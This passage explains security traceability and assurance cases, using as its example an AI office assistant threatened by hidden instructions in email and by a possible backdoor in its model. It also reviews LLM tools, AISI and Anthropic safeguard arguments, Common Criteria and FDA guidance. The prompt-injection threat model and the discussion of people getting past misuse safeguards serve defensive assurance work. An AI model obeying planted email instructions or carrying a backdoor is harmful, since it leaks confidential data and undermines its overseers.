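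The researchers then tried an indirect route from requirements to tests. The company's issue reports were linked to requirements, so they tried to trace each report to the code change that fixed the issue, and from there to the tests. Only about 10% of the reports named a code change. They also searched from code changes back to reports, because developers were supposed to describe changes in a template with a field for the issue, but they found few matches. When they read 50 of these descriptions, they found that automatic tools had filled in most of the templates, usually for other purposes. The project ended before they could test a solution.

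In an earlier study, *Challenges and Practices in Aligning Requirements with Verification and Validation*, Bjarnason, Runeson and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six software companies and found similar problems. At one company, staff created a new table of links for each project, which an interviewee called "a document that dies with the project". When someone later questioned an old test, staff had to investigate why it existed.

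The interviews suggest that links decay partly because requirements change without the testers hearing about it. Keeping a full table also takes time that managers would rather spend on other work, especially at a company with about 50,000 requirements. Even if a tool stores the links, they need an owner to check them when a requirement changes. The two companies with full tracing had customers or markets that required it.

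Fucci and colleagues found that the telecoms company's structure made this worse. Different departments managed the requirements and the tests in systems that did not connect, and each could assume that someone else was maintaining the links. They recommend tracking link maintenance on the same list as other development work and treating missing links as technical debt.

They also question whether companies need as much tracing as academics recommend. The telecoms company had thousands of developers and millions of lines of code, and it still delivered working products. This doubt is reasonable for ordinary features, because customers complain when one is missing. It is weaker for security, because a missing defence may cause no complaints until someone attacks.

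### Links to tests that miss the requirement

A link can also remain in place when its test doesn't fully check the requirement. For example, a test of R2 might send forbidden messages by email but never by calendar invitation. The matrix would show R2 as tested even though one route out of the company was untested.

In *Leveraging AI for Automated Requirement to Test Alignment in Automotive Embedded Systems*, Sjölander and Svantesson (2026) call these cases "alignment gaps". Their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, written with Volvo Cars, describes a program for finding them. The engineers they interviewed still relied on people to judge whether a test covered its requirement. One of the six companies in the earlier interviews had the same problem with tests that covered only part of a requirement.

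The program gives a requirement and its linked test to a language model, GPT-5.4 nano. It can also add background, such as descriptions of the car's signals and examples of good and bad tests. The model labels each line of the test by how well it checks the requirement, then scores the test as a whole.

To measure accuracy, the researchers planted faults in three lines of each test in 46 linked pairs. They counted a fault as caught if the faulty line got a worse label than the original.

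| Planted fault | Share caught |
|---|---|
| A signal swapped for a wrong one | 63.5% with the best background material |
| A function call replaced | 54.8% with all the background material |
| A subtle change, such as a slightly wrong expected value | 36.2% to 45.4%, depending on the background material |
| Average of the three kinds | About 44% to 54%, depending on the background material |

The program therefore missed about half the faults. It may do worse in practice, because an engineer checking a test has no correct original to compare it with. The model's labels also vary between runs, so the program may have caught some of the faults it seemed to detect only by chance.

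The program's overall scores are also hard to interpret. Tests paired with random requirements scored close to 1 out of 5, so the program could detect a completely wrong link. But the company's real pairs averaged only 2.5 to 2.7, between "poor" and "sufficient". Either the program scored them too low or many of the real tests had gaps, and the researchers had no expert ratings to show which.

If one link in five has a gap and a program catches half the gaps with no false alarms, a link that the program clears still has an 11% chance of having a gap. Such a program is useful as an extra check but cannot replace the person who reads both ends of the link. Sjölander and Svantesson agree, saying that such a program is not sufficient on its own for safety-critical requirements.

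They also asked eight people to review a test, four with the program and four without. The group with the program reported a lower workload (48.5 out of 100, against 63.3) but rated its own performance about the same. Eight people are too few to establish a benefit. Some participants said they would need extra time to check whether the program was right.

### Finding links with language models

Other researchers have used language models to find missing links, with very different results. Niu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *TVR*, worked on requirements for fault codes in cars. Their program correctly judged whether existing links were valid for 98.87% of 2,132 pairs, but about one in seven of the missing links it proposed was wrong. Huang, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Requirements Traceability Link Recovery in Industrial Settings*, searched for links in documents from a Japanese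 industrial system. Their F1 score was only 0.310, though a text-only method scored 0.114. If precision and recall were equal, a score of 0.310 would mean that the program found 31% of the real links and that 31% of its proposals were correct.

Much of the difference comes from the task. Niu and colleagues had requirements that followed four standard wording patterns, and the program could use similar pairs that people had already labelled. Huang and colleagues had to find 171 real links among about 13,000 possible pairs, and most of those links involved an image, such as a diagram. Keeping only the higher-confidence links removed correct links as well as wrong ones.

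Both studies linked requirements to other requirements. Linking requirements to security tests poses a further problem, because a test and its requirement may share few words. For example, R1 mentions confidential files, while the code that tests it searches for unique strings. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) points out that many methods for finding links assume a shared vocabulary or labelled examples, and that informal instructions to a language model provide neither.

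No tool in this research checks the whole chain from threat to monitoring. *LLMs in DevSecOps* (Chitraju and Pritom, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of language models in software security and found that most systems worked within a single stage, such as testing or code review. For a list of 40 threats, it makes more sense for people to create the links as they write the tests and for a language model to check them for mistakes afterwards. People then don't have to read hundreds of wrong links proposed by a model, and the model has the easier task of judging one link at a time.

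### The cost of upkeep and the temptation to cheat

Links for forty threats are far easier to maintain than links for 50,000 requirements, so a company can fully trace its security threats even if it traces ordinary features loosely. Fucci and colleagues also advise companies to trace selectively, while stressing the links between requirements and tests. Repeating tests takes more work than maintaining links. For the office assistant, changing a tag takes a minute, but a new model can require up to 29,900 test emails for R1 alone, as well as the campaigns run by people. The team can reduce this work by combining several changes into one release, though urgent security fixes should not wait for the others.

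A release check also gives developers a reason to do the minimum that satisfies it. Someone facing a deadline could add a tag to an unrelated test, or write an empty test that always passes. The telecoms company's template shows how a compulsory form can fill up with entries that are no use for tracing.

People can also weaken the requirement. At one company in the interview study, when the software missed its quality targets, staff changed the targets to match the software. For the office assistant, a developer could make R1 pass by raising the tolerated failure rate from 1 in 100 campaigns to 1 in 10. A manager who rewards high coverage also tempts staff to leave threats off the list, because each new threat lowers the percentage until someone writes a test for it.

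The team can make honest reporting easier by letting developers record "not tested" and ask for the risk to be accepted. If the only way to release is to show a pass, some people will produce a meaningless pass. Changes to requirements and risk ratings should need approval from someone who isn't responsible for the release date.

Someone outside the team should also pick a few links at random, read the items each one connects, and switch off the controls to see whether the tests fail. Suppose that 9 of the 36 linked tests in the larger company would pass whether or not the control worked. An auditor who checked five of the 36 at random would have a 79% chance of finding at least one of those nine.

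## Arguing from the links to a claim of security

The office assistant's matrix links T1, the threat of hidden instructions in an email, to two requirements, several test results and an alert. It has no place to explain why those results should reassure anyone, so the team writes that reasoning separately in an assurance case. For example, R1 allows the assistant to fail in one attack campaign out of 100. Whether that is safe enough depends on how many campaigns attackers run, what could stop an attempt from causing a leak, and how much harm a leak would do. At R1's limit, a company that faced one campaign a year could expect one failure a century, while a company that faced 1,000 could expect ten a year.

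### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice back more than fifty years in safety-critical industries. An assurance case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

*Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (Mohamad, 2023) gives a small example of a security assurance case for a supermarket's computer system. The top claim is that the system is "acceptably secure", and a context note cites the supermarket's own definition of that phrase. The argument divides the claim by the kinds of information the system holds, such as customer details and cashbox records, and then by the components that handle each kind. The evidence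 sits at the bottom, for example that a component encrypts its communications. The case also states the assumption that attackers cannot physically reach the system.

An assurance case can also record doubts, called defeaters. Goal Structuring Notation, the most common way of drawing these cases, has symbols for two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a counter-argument with its own support, such as a successful attack on a component claimed to be secure. An undercutting defeater is a fact that weakens the argument without showing that the claim is false, such as a flaw in a test the argument relies on.

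### A case for T1

Suppose the operations director would accept a 5% chance of a leak through T1 over the next three months. The team's top claim is that the chance is no higher than that, for the current version of the assistant and an outsider who can only send email. Five smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Support | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| C1. No message from the assistant leaves the company without an employee's approval. | Reviewers found no route around the approval gate, and the gate held every forbidden message in the test of R2. | The diagram may omit a route. |
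| C2. A campaign by a skilled person has a 25% chance of making the assistant try to send out confidential material. | This happened in 5 of 20 campaigns by people. | With only 20 campaigns, the true rate could be as high as 46%. |
| C3. The alert M1 locks 90% of those attempts. | M1 has caught planted events. | The team would need 29 varied events, all caught, to show this with 95% confidence. It plants one a month. |
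| C4. Employees approve one in five of the attempts that M1 misses. | None. This is an assumption. | Employees may approve far more when a message looks routine. |
| C5. The company will face no more than ten such campaigns in three months. | Records of past phishing. | Attackers may become more interested in the assistant. |

The argument combines these figures. If each campaign produces at most one attempt, its chance of causing a leak is 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.5%. Over ten campaigns, the chance of at least one leak is

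1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰ ≈ 4.9%,

which is just inside the director's limit. The assistant failed its test of R1, and the case uses the measured failure rate instead of the verdict. A failed test therefore doesn't automatically defeat the top claim, and a passed test wouldn't automatically establish it.

Writing the argument out also reveals weaknesses that are hard to see in the matrix. The multiplication assumes that employees are equally alert whether or not M1 has missed a message, but the two safeguards may fail together. If nobody marked a file as confidential, M1 will ignore it and an employee may see no reason to stop it. If employees approved everything that M1 missed, the chance of a leak would be about 22%. If the true rate in C2 were 46% and the other figures were unchanged, the chance would be about 9%. The director should therefore treat 5% as an optimistic estimate, not an upper limit.

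### One doubt about languages

Suppose a reviewer notices that all 319 campaigns in the test of R1 were in English, although the company also receives email in Polish. Every cell in the matrix is still full, and the coverage measures do not change. But C2 now has support only for English, and the attacker in R1 knows how the defences work and would choose the language in which they are weakest. Good results in English cannot make up for the lack of tests in Polish, because the attacker does not have to use English.

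The doubt also applies to C4. Employees who can't read Polish may approve a Polish message because they don't want to hold up a customer. In the worst case, every campaign leads to an attempt and employees approve everything M1 misses, which raises the chance of a leak over ten campaigns to about 65%. C1 still holds, and C3 probably does too, because neither the gate nor M1 depends on the wording of the email.

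This is an undercutting defeater. The team has lost its reason to believe that the assistant is no weaker in Polish, although nobody has shown that it is weaker. The team could run new campaigns in Polish and show employees a translation of each message. It would be quicker to keep Polish email away from the assistant until those campaigns are done and add that restriction to the top claim. The check that detects Polish would need its own test, since an attacker could hide a Polish sentence in an English email.

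### How vehicle makers derive a case

Five claims about one threat are easy to write by hand. A vehicle has far more assets and threats, and Mohamad and co-authors at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg developed a method called CASCADE for deriving a case from them. Mohamad's *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) demonstrates it on a headlamp system:

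| Step | Headlamp example |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The headlamp system is secure, assuming that it is physically protected. |
| Asset | Messages on the network that connects the vehicle's control units |
| Security goal | The messages keep their integrity, so that the headlamps cannot go off unintentionally during night driving. |
| Threat | An attacker fakes the signal that requests the lamps. |
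| Attack path | The attacker breaks into the navigation unit through its mobile connection. |
| Risk decision | Reduce the risk. |
| Requirement | The system checks that data comes from a valid sender. |
| Evidence | Records such as test results |

Most of these steps match links that the office assistant's team already records. CASCADE turns each into a claim, usually by denying that the attack can happen, and adds claims about the quality of the case itself. The case's writers must claim that each division of a claim is complete and that any evidence they cite gives enough confidence. In a case for T1, a claim that the list of attacks is complete might have led someone to ask about Polish. The claim would help only if someone checked it, since it is easy to write whether or not it is true.

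The headlamp example also has a gap in its reasoning. The claim about the attack path is that breaking into the navigation unit "is not possible", but the claim below it is only that the risk "is reduced". Evidence that the system checks senders could support only the weaker claim. A case for a language model would need a stated rate here, like the one in R1.

A security expert at Volvo Trucks evaluated CASCADE and found that it fitted the company's existing work well. The company also wanted the case to stay up to date throughout a product's life, which CASCADE does not cover. Few of the 51 publications on security assurance cases that Mohamad reviewed dealt with what happens after the case is written. For the office assistant, the release check could handle part of this upkeep by marking a claim as out of date whenever its supporting evidence becomes outdated.

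### What companies expect from security cases

Mohamad, Åström and colleagues (2020), in *Security Assurance Cases for Road Vehicles*, studied two large Swedish manufacturers, one of cars and one of trucks. At a workshop, twelve of the truck maker's staff came up with 13 uses for a security case. Security experts rated these five as the most valuable:

- proving to authorities that the company complies with a law or standard
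- assessing a product's security and planning improvements
- defending the company in court
- holding suppliers to their security requirements
- deciding whether a project is ready for production

The interviewees expected the workload to be heavy at first and to fall as teams reused parts of earlier cases. They worried about finding people with the right skills and about getting support at every level, from senior management to developers. One had seen staff take courses on safety cases and then find the real work much more complicated. These views were mostly predictions, because the company did not yet organise its security evidence into cases.

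A later study by the same group, *Managing Security Evidence in Safety-Critical Organizations* (2024), interviewed twelve people at six companies in several industries. Some said that the cost of working with security evidence could be considerable and the return hard to estimate. One thought that extra security work beyond a certain point "wastes a lot of energy". Another warned against storing all the evidence in one place, because attackers would find it useful. Neither study measured the hours or money that a case takes, or whether products with a case suffer fewer successful attacks. The argument for the expense therefore rests on better decisions and on the law, which already requires security cases for some vehicles.

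### From safeguard tests to a decision about an AI model

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has applied similar reasoning to misuse safeguards, which are measures that stop a model's own users from getting harmful help. In 2025 it published recommendations for developers of the most capable models. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must withstand and what the developer is assuming.
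2. List the safeguards, including those that control who can use the model and those that keep the other safeguards effective.
3. Gather evidence that they work, for example by paying people to attack them, and have outsiders collect or assess some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because people will find new ways around the safeguards.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down the justification.

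The first step turns a rule for users, "Users are not allowed to use the model to perform malicious cyber attacks", into a requirement that the system's safeguards prevent them from doing so. Unlike R1, this requirement sets no limit on the attacker's effort or success.

A follow-up, AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, addresses this with an example case for an imaginary developer. Testers estimate how much effort an attacker needs to get past the safeguards. The developer then enters that estimate, along with estimates of what the AI system can do and who might misuse it, into a model of how many people the extra effort would deter.

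Suppose 200 people a year would try to misuse a system, and testers needed 40 hours to defeat its safeguards. If 5% of those people would persist that long, ten would succeed each year instead of 200. The conclusion depends equally on the 40 hours, which comes from a test, and the 5%, which is a judgement about human behaviour. If someone then published a method that anyone could copy in minutes, the number could soon return to 200. The example case therefore relies on measuring risk continuously after release, for example by rewarding people who report new ways around the safeguards.

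### Anthropic's public and private links

Anthropic has published a real argument with a similar structure. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The argument covers the safeguards meant to stop people from using the model to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not yet determined whether the model was capable enough to need these safeguards, so the argument had to show that they met the ASL-3 standard, but not how dangerous the model was.

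| AISI's step | What Anthropic has made public |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Its measures must make it "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. |
| Safeguards | The main types, including classifiers that monitor the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of harmful information |
| Evidence | A report on the safeguards, with some details removed |
| Reassessment | A commitment to continued testing and improvement and, under a later policy, regular Risk Reports |
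| Justification | An argument that the safeguards meet the ASL-3 standard |

Anthropic says the internal version of the report contains more, including proprietary information, details that could help attackers and analyses that are still being refined. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of how testers defeated a classifier would also show attackers how to defeat it. But outsiders cannot tell whether the missing details would strengthen or weaken the argument. The forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* calls the published evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI decent, but "not a full valid safety case".

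Independent review could close part of that gap if reviewers saw the internal version. Anthropic's later policy goes some way towards this by requiring the company to publish Risk Reports that cover threat models as well as capabilities. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that these reports are due every three to six months, but that the company promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public review from outside.

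### Templates for AI systems

Developers who write such arguments from scratch may use the same words for different things. In January 2026, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, proposed reusable templates. They classify the claims, arguments and evidence in AI safety cases and provide four patterns for recurring problems:

- developers discover what a model can do only by testing it after training
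- nobody knows the right answer against which to judge the system
- the model keeps changing
- someone has to decide whether a measured risk is below a threshold

Traditional safety cases handle these badly because they were designed for systems with fixed specifications and known ways of failing.

The second problem often leads developers to argue that a system is no worse than whatever it replaces. Lee and colleagues point out that nobody may ever have certified the thing it replaces. The office assistant's company could argue that the assistant leaks no more than employees who fall for phishing, but it would first have to measure how often they do. The comparison could also mislead, because an attacker who finds an email that fools the assistant can use it against every copy, while employees differ in what fools them.

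The last problem appears in the case for T1, where the threshold is the director's 5%. A template would prompt the team to state that number and explain who chose it, but it would not show whether 5% was a sensible choice or whether the evidence was good.

### Collecting only favourable evidence

A team writing an assurance case starts with the conclusion that a system is secure enough and then looks for support. This invites confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and remember whatever agrees with what one already believes. The office assistant's team could write that the assistant resisted all 300 known malicious emails, that the gate held every forbidden message, and that an analyst answers alerts within 30 minutes. All of this would be true, but it would omit that people had succeeded in 5 of 20 campaigns.

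Commercial pressure can make this worse. One of the 13 uses in the vehicle study was for salespeople to prove to customers that the company had considered every relevant aspect of security. The truck maker's lawyer warned that opponents in a lawsuit could read the case and exploit any holes in it. The lawyer advised making the case complete, but a company could also respond by not writing down its doubts.

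Defenders of assurance cases can reply that a biased author would be just as biased without one, and that a written argument at least gives others something to criticize. This reply is persuasive only if someone does criticize the argument. Yu and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the developer reviews its own case and a certification authority then decides whether to accept it. The authority's reviewers normally know less about the system than its developers do. If they have to search hundreds of pages for the argument, they may spend their time on that and end up commenting on the presentation.

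Independence also helps little if reviewers see only what the authors chose to include. The office assistant's reviewer should receive every signed test record, including those the case does not cite, and should be free to run new tests. With all the records, the reviewer would find the 20 human campaigns in minutes.

The other reply is to make the search for counterarguments part of the work. Before each test, the team can write down which result would defeat the claim. It can also assign someone to try to defeat the top claim and judge that person by the doubts they find. A team that lists its own doubts may choose the ones it can already answer, while an outsider is more likely to raise others, such as the question about Polish.

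### Language models as reviewers

Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could do some of this reviewing. Four models from 2024 and 2025 each reviewed four existing assurance cases, including a security case for an instant-messaging server. They reviewed each case on four criteria, which ranged from whether the argument was understandable to whether a critic could defeat it. The researchers tried three styles of prompt and ran each combination five times, which produced 960 reviews.

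One of the researchers then scored every review from 1 (best) to 5 on whether it was informative, coherent and useful. DeepSeek-R1 did best, with an overall average of 1.95 when the prompt included step-by-step instructions and an example review. GPT-4o did worst, with an average of 3.59 when the prompt included neither. The reviews were weakest on usefulness, where average scores ranged from 1.9 to 3.9 even with the fullest prompt, depending on the model and the criterion.

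The models also rated the cases themselves, and they agreed with each other about as often as chance would predict. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. Each figure comes from only four cases, so the exact values mean little, but a company could have got a different verdict by choosing a different model.

Some of the errors would matter in a real review. An assurance case for a painkiller pump had two claims labelled G3. Only one lacked evidence, but Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both did. All four models sometimes missed unfinished claims. They also criticised cases for relying on documents that the researchers had not given them.

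Nobody had a complete list of the flaws in these cases, so the study could not measure what share the models found. It also provides little evidence about the much stronger models available now. Its conclusion that people still need to check the reviews remains sensible, because a fluent review can be wrong in ways that only someone who knows the system would notice.

Models are better suited to proposing doubts than to approving cases. DeepSeek-R1 flagged that a case for a self-driving system used the same operating logs to support two claims, and that the logs might not cover both. A person could check that quickly. If the office assistant's team used a model to generate 20 doubts about T1 and one of them was the missing Polish campaigns, the exercise would be worthwhile even if the other 19 were useless. Output that reported no problems would be much weaker evidence, since either the case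 could be sound or the model could have missed a flaw.

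## What certification schemes and regulators require

The company in the office assistant example chose its own threats, limits and reviewers. A company that wants a security certificate, or that makes medical devices or cars, has to satisfy certification bodies or regulators, which may want different evidence. Some require a written record of every link from threat to test, while others require a threat analysis and tests but no record of how they connect.

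### Threats, objectives and requirements in the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products such as smartcards and operating systems. A manufacturer describes its product and security claims in a document called a security target, and an independent laboratory checks the product against it. A national authority then issues the certificate.

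Common Criteria (2022) requires a security target to start with the threats, the security policies that apply and the assumptions about the product's environment. The security target then lists security objectives that address these, some for the product and some for its environment. It restates the product's objectives as security functional requirements, using a standard vocabulary so that evaluators know what to check and buyers can compare products.

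In the scheme's own example, threat T17 is that someone reads confidential information in transit between A and B. Objective OT12 is that the product keeps everything it transmits between A and B confidential. The author records that OT12 counters T17 and then picks functional requirements that achieve OT12.

The tracing has to work in both directions:

- Every threat, policy and assumption needs at least one objective.
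- Every objective must trace back to at least one threat, policy or assumption.
- Every objective for the product needs at least one functional requirement.
- Every functional requirement must trace back to at least one objective.

Unlike most of NASA's links, this chain starts from the threat. The author must also justify each set of links in writing, by showing that the product and its surroundings will counter the threat if they achieve the linked objectives. The tracing therefore contains a small part of an assurance case.

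However, "countered" can mean making an attack impossible, making it harder or reducing its effects, and the listed ways to reduce effects include insuring the asset. Insurance might cover the loss from a leaked file, but it wouldn't make the file secret again. A buyer therefore needs to read the justification as well as the table of links. Buyers and evaluators also need the current wording, because the Common Criteria (2025) list of corrections to the 2022 edition is 263 pages long.

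### How much testing a certificate needs

The remaining links connect functional requirements to interfaces and interfaces to tests. An interface here is any point where a user or another system can reach the product's security functions. Evaluators follow Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), which has three grades of test coverage. The scheme's standard assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, call for different grades, and EAL1 requires no coverage evidence from the developer.

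| Grade | What the developer must show | Standard levels |
|---|---|---|
| ATE_COV.1 | Which tests belong to which interfaces, even if some interfaces have no test | EAL2 |
| ATE_COV.2 | Adequate tests for every interface | EAL3 to EAL5 |
| ATE_COV.3 | Tests of every parameter of every interface | EAL6 and EAL7 |

At the first grade, the table only has to show how much the developer tested. If coverage is poor, the evaluator should do more independent testing to make up for it. Separate rules on depth require tests of the product's internal subsystems and, at higher grades, of the smaller modules that enforce the functional requirements.

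Even the third grade does not require testing every possible input. A two-byte message length has 65,536 possible values, but the developer can test a few typical ones along with zero and the maximum. The tests must cover every value that should make the product behave in a distinctly different way. The evaluator also considers inconsistent inputs, such as a message that is longer than its stated length.

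Some behaviour, including certain error messages, is practically impossible to trigger in a test. The developer may then verify it by another method, such as checking the source code, and the evaluator decides whether that method is acceptable. The developer may also include tests that do not correspond to any interface, which allows useful results from exploratory testing to be kept.

### A learned model inside a certified product

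If the office assistant's company applied for a certificate, the approval gate would suit the scheme well. A tester can list the cases in which the gate should behave differently, such as an internal address, an external address, an internal address that forwards mail outside, and a failed address lookup.

These grades are much harder to apply to the language model. A handful of test emails might satisfy an evaluator at the second grade, because the model has only one interface for email. At the third grade, the developer would have to cover every kind of email that changes the model's behaviour, and nobody can list them. The rule depends on the specification determining where behaviour changes, but in a learned model, training determines this.

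If the evidence needed to evaluate a third party's component is unavailable, Common Criteria rules place the component in the product's surroundings. The security target must then include the objective that the component works as intended. For the office assistant, that would mean assuming that the purchased model has no backdoor (threat T2). The certificate would still be formally correct, because it is conditional on the surroundings meeting their objectives, but a buyer who saw only the certificate would not know that nobody had examined the model.

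The company could avoid this by naming the model as a possible attacker and asking the laboratory to evaluate the gate:

| Threat | What the evaluation could cover | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Whether any message can reach an outsider without approval (R2) | How often the model obeys a malicious email (R1), unless the company writes its own requirement and the evaluator accepts a way to measure it |
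| T2 | Whether the gate holds when the model is hostile | Whether the model has a backdoor, and any false answers it gives employees |
| T3 | Who can question the assistant | What the model reveals to the people who can |

This certificate would cover less of the assistant, but its claims would have evidence behind them.

### What happened to certified products

In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) compared 5,356 Common Criteria certificates with the US National Vulnerability Database. They found at least one known vulnerability for 88 of the 1,631 active certificates and 274 of the 3,725 archived ones, or about 7% overall.

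This is a lower bound, because their software could match only 684 of the certificates to a product in the database. Of those, 53% had a known vulnerability. That figure is probably too high for certified products in general, since a product is more likely to be in the database if someone has reported a flaw in it. When the researchers checked a sample of the matches by hand, 89% were correct.

About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product's certification date. The other 41% were already public. The manufacturer may have fixed some of these before the evaluation, but the certification documents seldom make this clear. In one case, a manufacturer took three years after certification to fix three vulnerabilities that had been public beforehand.

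The researchers also checked whether stricter evaluation went with fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no consistent relationship:

| Strictness of | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |

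Products with stricter test coverage had less severe vulnerabilities on average, but hardly fewer of them. The testing may not explain this difference, because products at high levels may be simpler or researchers may examine them less. The analysis left out smartcards because that industry rarely reports flaws through the database.

Linking every listed threat to a test does not help with a threat that an assumption has excluded. Janovsky and colleagues describe a certified network camera whose certification report claims that attackers have "no chance to connect any malicious devices" to the camera's local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the network interface. The researchers also cite anecdotal evidence that some manufacturers narrow the scope of an evaluation instead of fixing flaws. Manufacturers pay the laboratories, which gives the laboratories a reason to be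 lenient, and outsiders usually cannot repeat the tests because the details are confidential.

### What the FDA wants medical device makers to trace

For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) recommends the opposite assumption, that manufacturers should treat a hospital's network as hostile, with an attacker on it who can alter, drop and replay messages. The guidance covers the security evidence that manufacturers should submit before selling a device. It replaced a June 2025 version on 3 February 2026, with changes to fit new quality rules that had taken effect the day before.

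The central document is a security risk management report, which should provide traceability between four items:

- **The threat model** identifies how someone could attack the device and the systems around it, including through suppliers and updates.
- **The risk assessment** scores each risk before and after the controls, and gives the criteria for accepting what remains.
- **The component list**, or software bill of materials, covers the manufacturer's own software and everything it bought or downloaded.
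- **The test documentation** shows whether the controls work.

One of the FDA's examples is an attack that restarts all the bedside monitors on a hospital network at once, when there are too few staff to watch every patient in person. With full traceability, a reviewer could start from that threat and find its risk score, the network software involved and the test of the control against it. If someone later found a flaw in the network software, the manufacturer could trace the links back to see which threats had become more serious.

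The component list should also give each component's support status, the date its support ends and its known vulnerabilities. These details suit ordinary software, but for a purchased language model they would not show where the training data came from or who could have altered the model, so they would help little with T2.

A second set of links connects parts of the architecture to security requirements. The FDA asks for at least four kinds of diagram, with explanatory text:

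| View | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Global system | The device and everything it connects to |
| Multi-patient harm | How the system resists or responds to an attack that could harm many patients |
| Updates and patches | The whole route from the update server to the device, including equipment that the manufacturer does not control |
| Security use cases | Functions through which an attack could affect safety, in states such as standby or delivering treatment |

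The amount of documentation should grow with the security risk. A thermometer with no connections needs little, but one that feeds readings into an automatic treatment system needs much more.

### Four kinds of security testing

The FDA recommends that a submission include four kinds of tests:

| Kind | What the manufacturer should provide |
|---|---|
| Security requirements | Evidence that it implemented each requirement successfully, with its reasons for where it drew the system's boundary |
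| Threat mitigation | Evidence that the controls work against the threats in the four views |
| Vulnerability testing | Results from malformed inputs, combinations of weaknesses, scans for known flaws and analysis of the code |
| Penetration testing | What testers found when they tried to break in, with their expertise, independence, methods, scope and time spent |

The first two kinds of test start from requirements and threats already in the record. Requirements and threats need separate tests because a device can meet a requirement and still be open to the threat behind it. For example, a device might encrypt every command, as its requirement specifies, but still obey an old command that an attacker recorded and sent again. The other two kinds of test can reveal threats that nobody had listed.

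Manufacturers should submit the original report from any outside tester and explain why they have not fixed particular findings. This makes it harder to submit only the favourable results. If they postpone a fix, they should state when it will arrive and whether devices already sold will get it. Testing should continue after release, for example once a year.

The recommendations do not specify how many times to repeat an attack. For a device that contains a learned model, the manufacturer would have to work that out, as the office assistant's team did for R1.

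### Advice and legal duties

The FDA says its guidance is not binding and uses "should" for what it recommends but does not require. The legal duties are in section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which took effect on 29 March 2023. They apply when a manufacturer seeks permission to sell a "cyber device", which is a device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets the ability to connect to the internet broadly, so even a USB port that technicians use only for servicing counts.

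| Subject | Duty under section 524B | FDA's advice |
|---|---|---|
| After release | Submit a plan to monitor, identify and address vulnerabilities, including how to disclose them | Name the people responsible, the sources they will check and the timetable for patches |
| Security process | Maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and release patches regularly, or as soon as possible for critical flaws | Provide a threat model, risk assessment, architecture views and tests, with traceability between them |
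| Components | Provide a software bill of materials | Make it machine-readable and include support dates |

Section 524B therefore requires several parts of the chain but does not mention links between them. The FDA's quality rules go a little further by incorporating the international standard ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to plan how they will trace design outputs to design inputs. A threat that never became a design input could still be missing from that trace.

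Most manufacturers are likely to find it easier to follow the FDA's advice than to defend an alternative. They can use a different approach, but they still have to convince the FDA's reviewers. Many devices reach the market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA gives the hypothetical example of an application for nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed against a recently discovered threat. Reviewers could ask for more data, and if the answer was inadequate, they would probably refuse to find the software equivalent. The law also prohibits failing to meet the process and patching duties.

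### Why the FDA does not estimate the likelihood of attack

Safety engineers often estimate how likely a failure is from past failures. The FDA considers it impossible to quantify the likelihood of a security incident from "historical data or modeling", so it asks manufacturers to assess exploitability instead, which is how easily someone could use a weakness.

The difference is clearest with a software fault that appears only occasionally in normal use. On safety grounds, the manufacturer might reasonably leave it unfixed. But an attacker could look for the conditions that cause the fault and create them continuously, so its past frequency could not be used to estimate how often it would occur during an attack.

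This view doesn't rule out requirements like R1, which allows at most 1 in 100 attack campaigns to succeed. R1 measures exploitability, as the chance that an attack succeeds under stated conditions once someone has decided to attack. The assurance case for T1 also used an estimate of attack frequency, that the company would face no more than ten campaigns in three months. That estimate came from records of past phishing, the kind of evidence the FDA rejects.

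Without an estimate of how many campaigns attackers will run, the company can still claim that each campaign has about a 0.5% chance of causing a leak, if its other estimates are right. It can no longer claim a 5% chance over three months. If attackers ran 1,000 campaigns, the chance of at least one leak would be over 99%. A reviewer who followed the FDA's approach would assume that someone will keep trying and ask whether the company could tolerate a successful attack.

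A measured rate can also go out of date. The FDA expects weaknesses to become easier to exploit over a device's lifetime. Before release, a manufacturer can either assume the worst case and add controls, or justify a lower rating for the device's whole life. A lower rating would be hard to defend for a language model, because adaptive attacks have defeated many published defences. A failure rate is useful for comparing two versions of a model, but for a medical device it would be a weak reason to leave out a control such as the approval gate.

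The FDA's approach gives a manufacturer less basis for deciding which attacks to address first, because it treats every attack as possible and assigns none a probability. The manufacturer can partly rank attacks by exploitability and severity, but those measures do not distinguish an attack that would profit criminals from one that nobody has a reason to attempt.

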